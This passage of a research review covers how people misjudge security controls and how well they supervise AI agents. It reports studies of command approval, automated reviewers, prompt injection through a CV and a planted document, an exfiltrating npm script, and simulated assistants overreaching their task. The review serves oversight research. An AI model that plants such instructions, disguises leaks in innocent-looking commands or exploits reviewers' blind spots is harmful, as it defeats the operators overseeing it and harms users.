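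Their argument is stronger against using explanations to predict new decisions than against using them to check a decision already made. The highlighted path exposed a wrong exit whether or not it reflected how the AI had chosen. If a reviewer's stated reason for allowing a deletion is that the user had approved it, the operator can look for the approval. But this helps only if the reviewer gives reasons for the actions it allows, which Claude Code's classifier does not do.

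## Studies of people using security controls

Security controls resemble an agent's safeguards more closely than automated advice does. They encrypt emails, block network connections or refuse to open files, and the people responsible must decide how far to rely on them. Since the 1990s, researchers have observed people using such controls. People often misjudge them, even though most are far simpler than an automated reviewer and their settings are visible on the screen.

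### Showing people that encryption is on

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Software can show users this step or hide it, and the protection is the same either way, so any difference in how people judge the protection must come from what they see.

The case for showing people the encrypted text began with *Confused Johnny* (Ruoti, Kim and colleagues, 2013). It mainly compared Pwm, which encrypted messages automatically inside Gmail, with Message Protector, a separate program in which people encrypted the text themselves and pasted the scrambled result into an email. People who encrypted by hand made fewer mistakes and did better on a quiz about the system. Some Pwm users hesitated to trust a tool that worked so invisibly. But the two programs differed in many other ways, so seeing the scrambled text may not explain these results.

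Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, therefore built two versions of Pwm that differed little except in how people encrypted and sent a message. In one, a single button did both. In the other, people pressed "Encrypt", saw the scrambled text, and then pressed "Send". The researchers analysed results from 51 people, mostly students, who each completed six tasks such as emailing a Social Security number to an employer.

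| Measure | Automatic, text hidden (27 people) | Manual, text shown (24 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Knew who could read the message | 85% | 83% |
| Knew whether Pwm verified the sender | 63% | 63% |
| Knew whether Pwm protected against alteration | 81% | 71% |
| Sensitive messages sent unencrypted | 1 | 2 |

Three more unencrypted messages went out before their senders had seen any difference between the versions. Ruoti and colleagues concluded that the visible step was very unlikely to improve understanding or prevent mistakes to any meaningful degree. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 51 people, because by their own calculation they would have needed 774 to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. For the question of who could read the message, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 points worse with the manual version to 18 points better.

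The automatic version also showed people some of what it was doing. Both versions had tutorials covering the quiz topics and paused for 1.5 seconds per recipient to display a line such as "Encrypting for bob@gmail.com". Ruoti and colleagues think these additions gave people whatever benefit the scrambled text had provided in 2013. If so, people need some sign of what the software is doing, but it doesn't have to be the scrambled text.

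*Leading Johnny to Water* (Atwater, Bocovich and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people trust email encryption more when they can see the encrypted text. Its 36 participants, nearly all students, used both a browser extension that worked inside the email page and a separate desktop program. The extension showed the encrypted text to half of them and hid it from the rest. Only one person raised any concern about the hidden text. Asked which tool they trusted more, 25 participants had no preference, and nine of those said they would go by the developer's reputation or look into it first.

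Ten of the other 11 trusted the desktop program more, mostly because it seemed separate from the internet. Both tools contacted a server, though, and browsers usually confine extensions more tightly than operating systems confine desktop programs. Several people also mentioned the warnings their browser displayed when they installed the extension. Accurate information about the extension's powers had lowered their trust in it, while they did not suspect the desktop program, which needed no such permission. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the scrambled text. The reasons people gave are better evidence about that effect, and hardly any of them concerned the scrambled text.

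A larger project did find that a visible sign of encryption changes people's attitudes. Stransky, Wermke and colleagues (2021), in *On the Limited Impact of Visualizing Encryption*, ran five online studies with 683 people. In four of them, participants watched a recording of a messaging app and answered ten questions about its trustworthiness, security and privacy. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from −2 to +2.

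The sentence "Messages to this chat are now encrypted" raised the average score by 0.68 compared with no sentence. Changing "encrypted" to "end-to-end encrypted" left no measurable benefit over no sentence, although this is the stronger promise because it means not even the messaging company can read the messages. Adding a picture of a shield to the first sentence lowered the score by 0.70. Adding animations, such as text dissolving into gibberish and back, had no reliable effect beyond that of the sentence alone.

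The last study used a fictional app so that opinions of WhatsApp would not affect the answers. The sentence alone raised scores by 0.45 compared with showing nothing, and the sentence with an animation raised them by 0.40 to 0.71. One of these animations made messages disappear after a while, which has nothing to do with encryption. When Stransky and colleagues asked how people judge whether an app sends messages securely, a third mentioned the provider's reputation and 29% mentioned encryption. Another 29% said they wouldn't know how to tell whether an app used encryption.

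These scores measure how secure an app seems. Nobody saw the same sentence on an unencrypted app, where it would have been false but would probably have raised trust just as much. The added trust may still have made people's judgements more accurate. In the first study, 50 of the 80 people who already used an app that encrypts messages end to end by default preferred something less secure, such as ordinary email or text messages, for confidential conversations. Reassurance can help people who undertrust a good safeguard, but it would harm people who overtrust a bad one. Distler, Lallemand and Koenig (2020), in *Making Encryption Feel Secure*, warn that a gap between perceived and actual security can lead to risky behaviour. Slides for *Improving Mental Models Of End To End Encrypted Communications*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describe some people who wrongly think encryption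 protects them from anything and others who wrongly think anyone who works in IT can break it.

The studies conflict less than they first appear to. A plain statement that encryption is on affects how secure people feel, and perhaps helps them avoid mistakes. Scrambled text makes the safeguard visible but not legible, because nobody can tell from it who holds the key. That is probably why showing it has added little measurable effect. These experiments came closest to testing legibility with Ruoti's question about who could read a message, which most people in both groups answered correctly.

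### Where the judgement goes wrong

People can misjudge a control that is in plain view because they don't look at it, because they look but don't understand it, or because they understand what it says and still mispredict what it will do. Let *a* be the share of people who look, *u* the share of those who understand the words, and *e* the share of those who can then predict the effect. The share who end up with a correct prediction that they can justify is

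*a* × *u* × *e*.

If people have a one-half chance of succeeding at each of the three steps, only 12.5% complete them all. Perfect wording would raise that to 25%. But if only one person in ten looks, no improvement in the wording or the rules can raise the total above 10%, and a designer who improves only those may conclude that people can't be helped.

### Not looking

Habituation is the best-studied reason people ignore security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply on the second showing. Warnings that kept changing appearance held people's attention better.

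The same group later tested whether this carries over to behaviour outside the scanner. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had people install apps on their own phones for three weeks, with a privacy warning each time. People heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower for those whose warnings varied in appearance. A second experiment, which followed people through a working week, found that attention partly recovered overnight. So showing warnings less often should also help, and designers can do this by dropping the ones that rarely matter.

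Changing a warning's colour or layout doesn't help someone who never understood the warning. Any benefit may eventually wear off, since three weeks is a short time compared with the years people use a phone.

People heed some security warnings and ignore others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Users went past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They went past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, which websites use to prove their identity.

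Habituation may explain part of that 70%, but so may sound judgment. Many certificate warnings appear because an honest site has made an administrative mistake, such as letting its certificate expire. Someone who has seen twenty of these without harm has correctly learned that the warning is often a false alarm. The click alone doesn't show whether the person had stopped reading warnings or had read this one and judged it correctly. The same is true when users approve nearly all of Claude Code's prompts.

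Until 2015, Android showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they had to accept the whole list or not install it. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In each study, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know that the permissions existed, although they had tapped past such a list every time they installed an app.

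### Looking without understanding

Felt and colleagues also asked the online group three questions about what particular permissions allowed an app to do. Only 3% answered all three correctly, so the list would not have been a good guide to what an app could do even if everyone had paid attention to it.

Android now asks about the most sensitive permissions, such as the camera or location, when an app wants to use them. This makes the request hard to miss and gives some clue to its purpose, but users still understand permissions poorly. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, surveyed 1,559 smartphone users and found that only 6.1% could accurately work out what a group of permissions covers from the information the phone provides. This figure and the earlier comprehension figure come from different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the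 redesign, which dealt mainly with attention, improved understanding.

In *A Brick Wall, a Locked Door, and a Bandit* (2011), Raja, Hawkey and colleagues redrew the warnings of a personal firewall, a program that controls which connections a computer makes and accepts. Their pictures showed the firewall as a wall with a door and an attacker as a burglar. People understood these warnings better than ones based on a popular product, and were more likely to make the safe choice.

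*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's attempt to rewrite Chrome's certificate warning. The researchers shortened the text, removed technical terms and tested the result with real users. They report that they failed to produce a warning people understood well, but nearly 30% more users stayed away from the suspect site. They credit the layout, which gave the safe choice a bright button and made the option to proceed less prominent.

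That redesign reduced risk without improving people's ability to judge it, which is probably a good tradeoff for a browser with billions of users. The approach depends on the designer knowing the right answer in advance, because the same layout also steers people away from legitimate sites with expired certificates. A bright button doesn't help an operator decide whether an agent should delete a particular database unless someone already knows that the deletion is wrong.

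The browser's lock icon shows how a visible, accurate sign can mislead. The lock meant that the connection to a website was encrypted, so others on the network couldn't read or alter the data sent over it. It didn't indicate whether the people running the site were honest. When Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would drop the icon, it cited its 2021 research, in which only 11% of participants correctly understood what the lock meant. Google was concerned that people thought it meant a site was trustworthy, when nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, now use encrypted connections too.

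The spread of encryption had also removed what value the misreading once had. If a share *P* of phishing pages and a share *H* of honest pages show a lock, then

odds of phishing after seeing a lock = odds before × *P* / *H*.

Suppose that *P* was 10% and *H* was 50% in the early days. Seeing a lock cut the odds of phishing to a fifth of what they had been, so a person who trusted locked sites was reasoning badly but was often right. Once both shares reach 95%, seeing a lock doesn't change the odds. Trusting it has become dangerous, even though the icon and its official meaning haven't changed.

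Chrome replaced the lock icon with a neutral one that opens the site's settings, and kept its "Not secure" label for pages without encryption. This makes sense if people treat any badge as an endorsement. People also have a long record of overlooking such badges. Stransky and colleagues cite an experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which 67 people used a banking website, and most of those whose security indicators had been removed carried on. People are poor at noticing when a reassuring sign is missing, so exceptions need to be marked explicitly.

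### Understanding the words but not the effect

Windows file permissions are short rules, each allowing or denying a person or group an action on a file or folder. The rules become hard to understand when two of them apply to the same request and conflict, though almost anyone could read one alone.

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, gave participants the job of letting a user called Jana read and change a file. Jana belongs to two groups, one with access to the file and one that a rule bars from it. If two rules cover the same file but different people or groups, Windows lets the deny rule win, so Jana is locked out. The obvious remedy is a new rule:

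1. The group's rule says that its members may not open the file.
2. The new rule says that Jana may read and change the file.

Someone who selects Jana's name in the permissions window now sees ticks under "Allow". But Jana still can't open the file, because the group's deny rule also overrides an allow rule for one person. Many participants added the new rule and assumed they had finished. Windows could calculate and show the combined result of the rules, but it took three clicks to reach.

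This mistake is relatively harmless, because it blocks someone who should have access, and Jana will soon complain. The opposite mistake lets in someone who should be kept out, and nobody is likely to complain about it. In another task, one rule denies a user called Lance access to a folder, and a second allows Lance's group to open a gradebook inside that folder. Windows lets Lance open the gradebook, because a rule for a file overrides a rule for the folder that contains it. An administrator who has learned from Jana's case that deny rules win will expect Lance to be kept out.

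Reeder and colleagues proposed instead that the more specific rule should win a conflict, and that a deny rule should take precedence only if neither rule is clearly more specific.

| Rules in conflict | Windows | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|
| Jana's group denied a file; Jana allowed the same file | Denied | Allowed |
| Lance denied a folder; Lance's group allowed one file in it | Allowed | Denied |

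Switching between the two methods reverses the effect of both pairs of rules without changing their text. An administrator who has memorized the rules therefore can't predict what they will do without knowing how the system combines them. The deny and allow rules in coding agents raise the same difficulty.

Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy, changing what the screen shows and changing how the rules combine. Maxion and Reeder (2005), in *Improving User-Interface Dependability through Mitigation of Human Error*, took the first approach with an interface called Salmon, which showed the information needed for each step, including the combined effect of the rules. Compared with the Windows XP window, Salmon raised the task success rate by up to 300% and cut one class of error by up to 94%.

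The Expandable Grid is a table with people along one side, files along the other, and a coloured square wherever they meet, green if that person can open that file and red if not. According to *Expandable Grids*, a project page from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, the grid spares people from working out how the rules interact. *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of it against the Windows XP window with 36 people, who did far better with the grid on a broad range of tasks.

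That comparison changed two things at once. The researchers note in slides from Carnegie Mellon (2009) that their grid also settled conflicts differently, by applying the most recent rule. They ran a second study with 54 people to separate the effects. One group used the grid with the proposed method, another used the grid with Windows's own method, and a third used the ordinary Windows window.

The method for combining rules greatly affected accuracy, even when people used the same grid. On tasks where people had to change something, the proposed method improved accuracy by up to 78%. On other tasks, whichever method already produced the intended result did better. In Jana's case, a better display wasn't enough. With the grid and the Windows method, a person can click Jana's red square to allow access, but the square stays red. The person can now see that Jana is still locked out, which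 the ordinary window concealed, but has no simple way to fix it.

That red square counts as a success for judging a safeguard, because someone who fails the task and knows it has a more accurate picture than someone who fails and thinks they succeeded. The studies scored whether people ended up with the right permissions. An experiment on calibration would have asked participants, before they finished, whether Jana could open the file.

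The proposed method also has a drawback. If a specific rule beats a general one, an exception that somebody made for Jana two years ago will survive a new ban on her whole group. Under the Windows method, a ban on the same file would override the exception. That rule makes some exceptions impossible, but it also protects against forgotten ones. Anyone who checked the grid would see the old exception as a green square in a red column.

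A grid works because people and files can be listed. An agent can write endlessly many commands, so no table could show how its rules affect them all, and a designer would have to choose examples.

Readable text can also mislead when a setting depends on circumstances that the screen leaves out. Raja, Hawkey and Beznosov (2009), in *Revealing Hidden Context*, studied the firewall in Windows Vista. It kept separate settings for different kinds of network, such as one at home and one in a café, but its basic window didn't show this. A person could understand that the firewall was "on" and still be wrong about what would happen after taking the laptop somewhere else. When the researchers added the network's type and connection to the window, people understood the firewall's configuration significantly more accurately. Their prototype was more complicated than the original, which shows that a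 simpler screen is not always more legible. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw similarly depended on the length of the session, which no window displayed.

When people grant an app a permission, they aren't told how often the app will use it. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people phones that logged each time an app tried to access a protected resource, such as their location. The logs held 27 million data points, or about 750,000 per person. In interviews afterwards, at least 80% of participants said they would have liked to prevent at least one of the requests, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. Many of them had presumably understood that an app could access their location but had not expected it to do so while the phone was in their pocket. Asking for approval every time would not solve this, because nobody could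 answer 750,000 prompts.

Professionals make such mistakes too. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined the rule sets of 37 company firewalls for 12 kinds of error, such as letting outsiders reach the firewall's own controls. Most of the firewalls were badly configured, and the complicated ones tended to have more errors. Wool measured complexity as

rules + objects + *i*(*i* − 1)/2,

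where objects are the named computers and networks that the rules mention, and *i* is the number of network connections on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of connections between which traffic can pass. A firewall with 50 rules, 60 objects and 4 connections scores 116. Doubling the connections to 8 adds 22 points, even if nobody writes another rule.

Wool repeated the survey in 2010 with a larger sample from two manufacturers, in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*. Firewalls were still poorly configured, and complexity was still associated with errors. In the first survey, newer software versions had fewer errors, but this pattern did not reappear.

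These are correlations, and large organisations with complicated networks may differ in other ways, such as having more people who edit the rules. Wool also counted errors in the files without asking the administrators what they thought their firewalls allowed. Some may have known about a gap and left it because closing it would have broken something. But it is hard to believe most of them knowingly left the firewall's own controls open.

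The closest thing to an Expandable Grid for firewalls is a program that administrators can query about the rules. Fang, which Mayer, Wool and Ziskind described in 2000, reads a firewall's configuration and finds, for example, which outside computers can reach a given server. The administrator can guess the answer first and compare it with the result.

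## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Safeguards on AI agents are often harder to check than a firewall's rules, because many depend on how a model judges an action or how a person answers a prompt. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran experiments on people supervising agents. Most groups measured how many of an agent's bad actions participants caught, but hardly any asked participants how many they expected to catch.

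### Rules that people write themselves

In August 2026 Yan tested whether people are better protected when they set an agent's rules themselves. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as tidying an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

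One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Measure | Approval of every action (34 people) | Automated review (44) | Own rules (35) |
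|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

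Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision for later. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 produced prompts, of which people approved 133. The weaker protection came from how people answered these prompts. If they had approved prompts at the same rate as the group that saw every action, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, much the same as that group did.

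It is unclear why they approved so many. The prompts left out actions that people had already banned, so the remaining ones may have bothered them less. But this can't explain the whole gap, because this group let 60% of overreaching actions run, even with the banned actions counted in the total, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but this can't be tested with Yan's data.

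An "ask" rule is easy to understand, and people could predict that the assistant would ask. They were worse at predicting their own answers. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a prompt later asked a participant to approve an overreach action of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of these.

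Choosing "ask" was still reasonable in most categories, because a "never" rule for spending, sending and deleting would have blocked six of the eleven actions the task required. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked no required actions, since both actions in that category were overreach, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask" there too because they had no way of knowing what the assistant would try.

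All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, and their ratings of how clearly they understood what each decision allowed did not differ reliably. Feeling in control was therefore a poor guide to how well people were protected. These ratings aren't direct evidence of overtrust, because Yan did not ask participants how much overreach they expected their safeguard to stop.

The experiment's design limits what it can show. The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the person, so the experiment does not test what happens when a reviewer misses some. An action can also be overreach without being harmful. People approved 98 of the 109 prompts about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and many would presumably welcome that call.

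Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the own-rules group alone, which grew from 16 to 35. The later recruits might have differed from the earlier ones, but they did not create the gap between the own-rules and per-action approval groups, which was 25.0 points among the 94 people assigned at random.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic reported a much larger experiment the same month, which compared people's answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

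Testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command the other missed, and subtraction gives the remaining counts.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. If their misses had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. They caught only six, so testers tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. Adding human review to an automated reviewer may therefore stop fewer additional commands than an operator would expect from their separate catch rates.

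Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation for the drop, but it accounts for less of it if the testers who reached 50 prompts were quicker to approve commands from the start.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving commands. Developers might take more care with their own files. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this experiment. It also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Even so, a gap of 75 points is strong evidence that auto mode gave more protection than these testers did.

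The experiment doesn't show whether people overtrust approval prompts, automated reviewers, both or neither, because Anthropic doesn't report how well the testers thought they were doing or how much they would have trusted auto mode.

People did far better than Anthropic's testers in an online game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026). Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that were also meant to be clearly dangerous.

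Different commands may explain some of that gap, but the players' expectations probably explain more. They had chosen to play a game about catching threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, so they had good reason to read each one. Such threats are rare in ordinary work. The game is therefore more useful for comparing kinds of threat than for estimating how many threats a working developer would catch.

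Players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. For example, they refused a routine command to clear a project's build folder 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. This command runs whatever script a project file stores under the name "analyze", which in the game included sending data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in the agent's log, just above the prompt. Players missed three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to leak data or run outside code. They could see the information they needed, but had to connect it to an innocent-looking command.

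### Displays that explain what the agent did

A person checking an agent's work after it has finished has to rely on the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, people used the existing trace, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

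The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes it easy to see that an agent took sensible steps, but not whether it carried them out correctly.

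The last study added the checklist to the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Every participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. The researchers report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

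| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people caught an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

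The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because people rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the old display. This resembles the Australian vehicle experiments, in which transparency mostly helped people accept good advice.

With the old display, people were about equally confident whether they caught an error or missed it, but with the new one they were more confident about the errors they missed. These averages rest on 11 missed and 13 caught errors per display, and the intervals are so wide that even the direction of most effects is uncertain. The result is still worrying, because operators who feel sure are less likely to check again.

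The problem may stem partly from the checklist's source. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so a green tick could appear beside a requirement that the agent had only claimed to meet. Anthropic removes that kind of account from the input to auto mode's classifier, whereas this display made it more prominent.

### Taking part in the plan

People might judge an agent more accurately if they helped direct it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out in a simulation. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome and, later, whether they trusted the execution.

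The results for the 63 people who could do neither give the clearest picture of how well trust followed performance.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (1 to 5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
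| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 87% of people trusted a plan and 54% of runs succeeded. Trust also varied much less than success, ranging from 79% to 94% while success ranged from 0% to 98%. The currency plan looked sensible, but it put two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. To spot the problem, a reader had to know that the agent could perform only one action per step. The tutorial explained this, but most people trusted the plan anyway.

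He and colleagues conclude that taking part in planning did not improve calibration. Their score for trust in plans is weak evidence for this, because trust counted as justified only if the plan earned the top rating. People were therefore penalised for trusting the credit card plan, which usually worked, and rewarded for trusting the trip plan, which almost never did. All four groups scored about 50%, which is what someone who trusted every plan would have scored.

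The execution score is a better measure because it compares trust with the actual outcome. People judged between 64% and 66% of outcomes correctly, however involved they were. Trusting every outcome would have scored 54% in the group with no involvement, so people could tell good outcomes from bad to some extent, but taking part did not help them.

Involvement had mixed effects on the work. People who could edit plans slightly improved the flawed currency plan but made some of the good plans worse. Stepwise control raised the success rate on the trip task from 6% to 23%, because people could correct the agent's choice of itinerary. People who were more involved also reported more mental effort. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so the success rates don't apply to current agents. People may well still trust plausible plans from newer agents in the same way.

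*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines how often an agent should stop and ask a person to check its work. An early mistake can spoil every later step if the agent asks only at the end, but asking after every step may save the person little or no effort. The method schedules checks by comparing the time a check takes with the expected time needed to find a mistake and redo the steps after it. In one example, where early steps fail more often than later ones, the agent first asks after single steps, then lets two steps pass before asking again.

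One experiment compared a schedule of checks during a task with a single check at the end. Each of 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late.

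Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, but not whether the checks gave people a more accurate idea of how reliable the agent was. People seem to have needed help with this. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although the simulated agent got one shopping step in eight wrong, a higher rate than in either of the other tasks. They seem to have judged the agent by how easy the task would be for a person. People who judge agents this way may find a safeguard fussy if it checks in proportion to real error rates.

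### Warnings that reassure

A safeguard can also raise trust just by being visible. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a job applicant's CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates. Participants received one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

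The noticing rates were 8.6% with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. As in the maze experiments, the effort of checking mattered, and alerts helped most where people could check the output easily. With an agent that searched the web, the rate rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert, but for choosing travel options, which took more checking, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%.

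People who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often came away trusting the agent more, even though it had just misled them. One took the alerts as a sign that "thoughtful safeguards are in place". Li and colleagues also argue that people welcome alerts as useful friction, because the group that received them rated the experience as the most pleasant. But within that group, the people who missed the attack despite the alerts gave higher ratings (4.59) than those who noticed it (3.96).

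These figures are approximate because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people, but their tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. The difference between the notice and the other two warnings is large enough that it probably holds whichever group sizes are correct, but the difference between the reminder and the alert may not.

### The same facts in a different arrangement

None of these experiments changed how well people could understand a safeguard while keeping how much it stopped the same, so they can't show whether legibility itself improves people's judgement.

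| Experiment | What varied | What it recorded about trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | Who makes each decision, and when | Feeling of control |
| Anthropic | Whether a person or a model reviews a command | Nothing |
| Wauters | The kind of command | Nothing |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | The display, including a new checklist | Confidence in each judgement |
| He and colleagues | The person's part in planning and execution | Trust in each plan and execution |
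| Zhou and colleagues | The timing and number of checks | Preference between schedules |
| Li and colleagues | The kind of warning | Change in trust in the agent |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on requests that look harmless by themselves. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so the person can spot the violation only by connecting the request to the earlier copying.

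Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four approval screens. One screen gave a short description of the action, and another added its exact details. The other two contained identical facts: the details, the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done. One listed the events in chronological order. The other linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice data, but did not say whether this broke the user's instruction.

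| Screen (20 people each) | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 0.210 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 0.187 |
| All facts, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 0.164 |
| All facts, linked and summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 0.143 |

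Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts better was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, from 39 of 120 to 29 of 120. The adjusted drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point increase. The better arrangement probably helped, but only 20 people used each screen, so it might have made no difference.

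It did not help with every kind of violation. When people had to follow a chain across several steps to spot the problem, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on both screens. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The Brier score measures how well confidence matches results, and lower is better. If *c* is a person's confidence that a decision is right, and *o* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is the average of

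(*c* − *o*)².

The linked screen had the best score, which Hossain and colleagues describe as better calibration. But the score also improves when people get more decisions right, and this explains nearly all of the difference between the linked and time-ordered screens. Someone who is right a share *a* of the time and always states that share as their confidence scores *a*(1 − *a*). That would give 0.174 for people with the time-ordered screen, who were right 77.5% of the time, and 0.155 for people with the linked screen, who were right 80.8% of the time. Both groups scored about 0.01 better than these figures, so there is little sign that people with the linked screen knew better which of their decisions to doubt.

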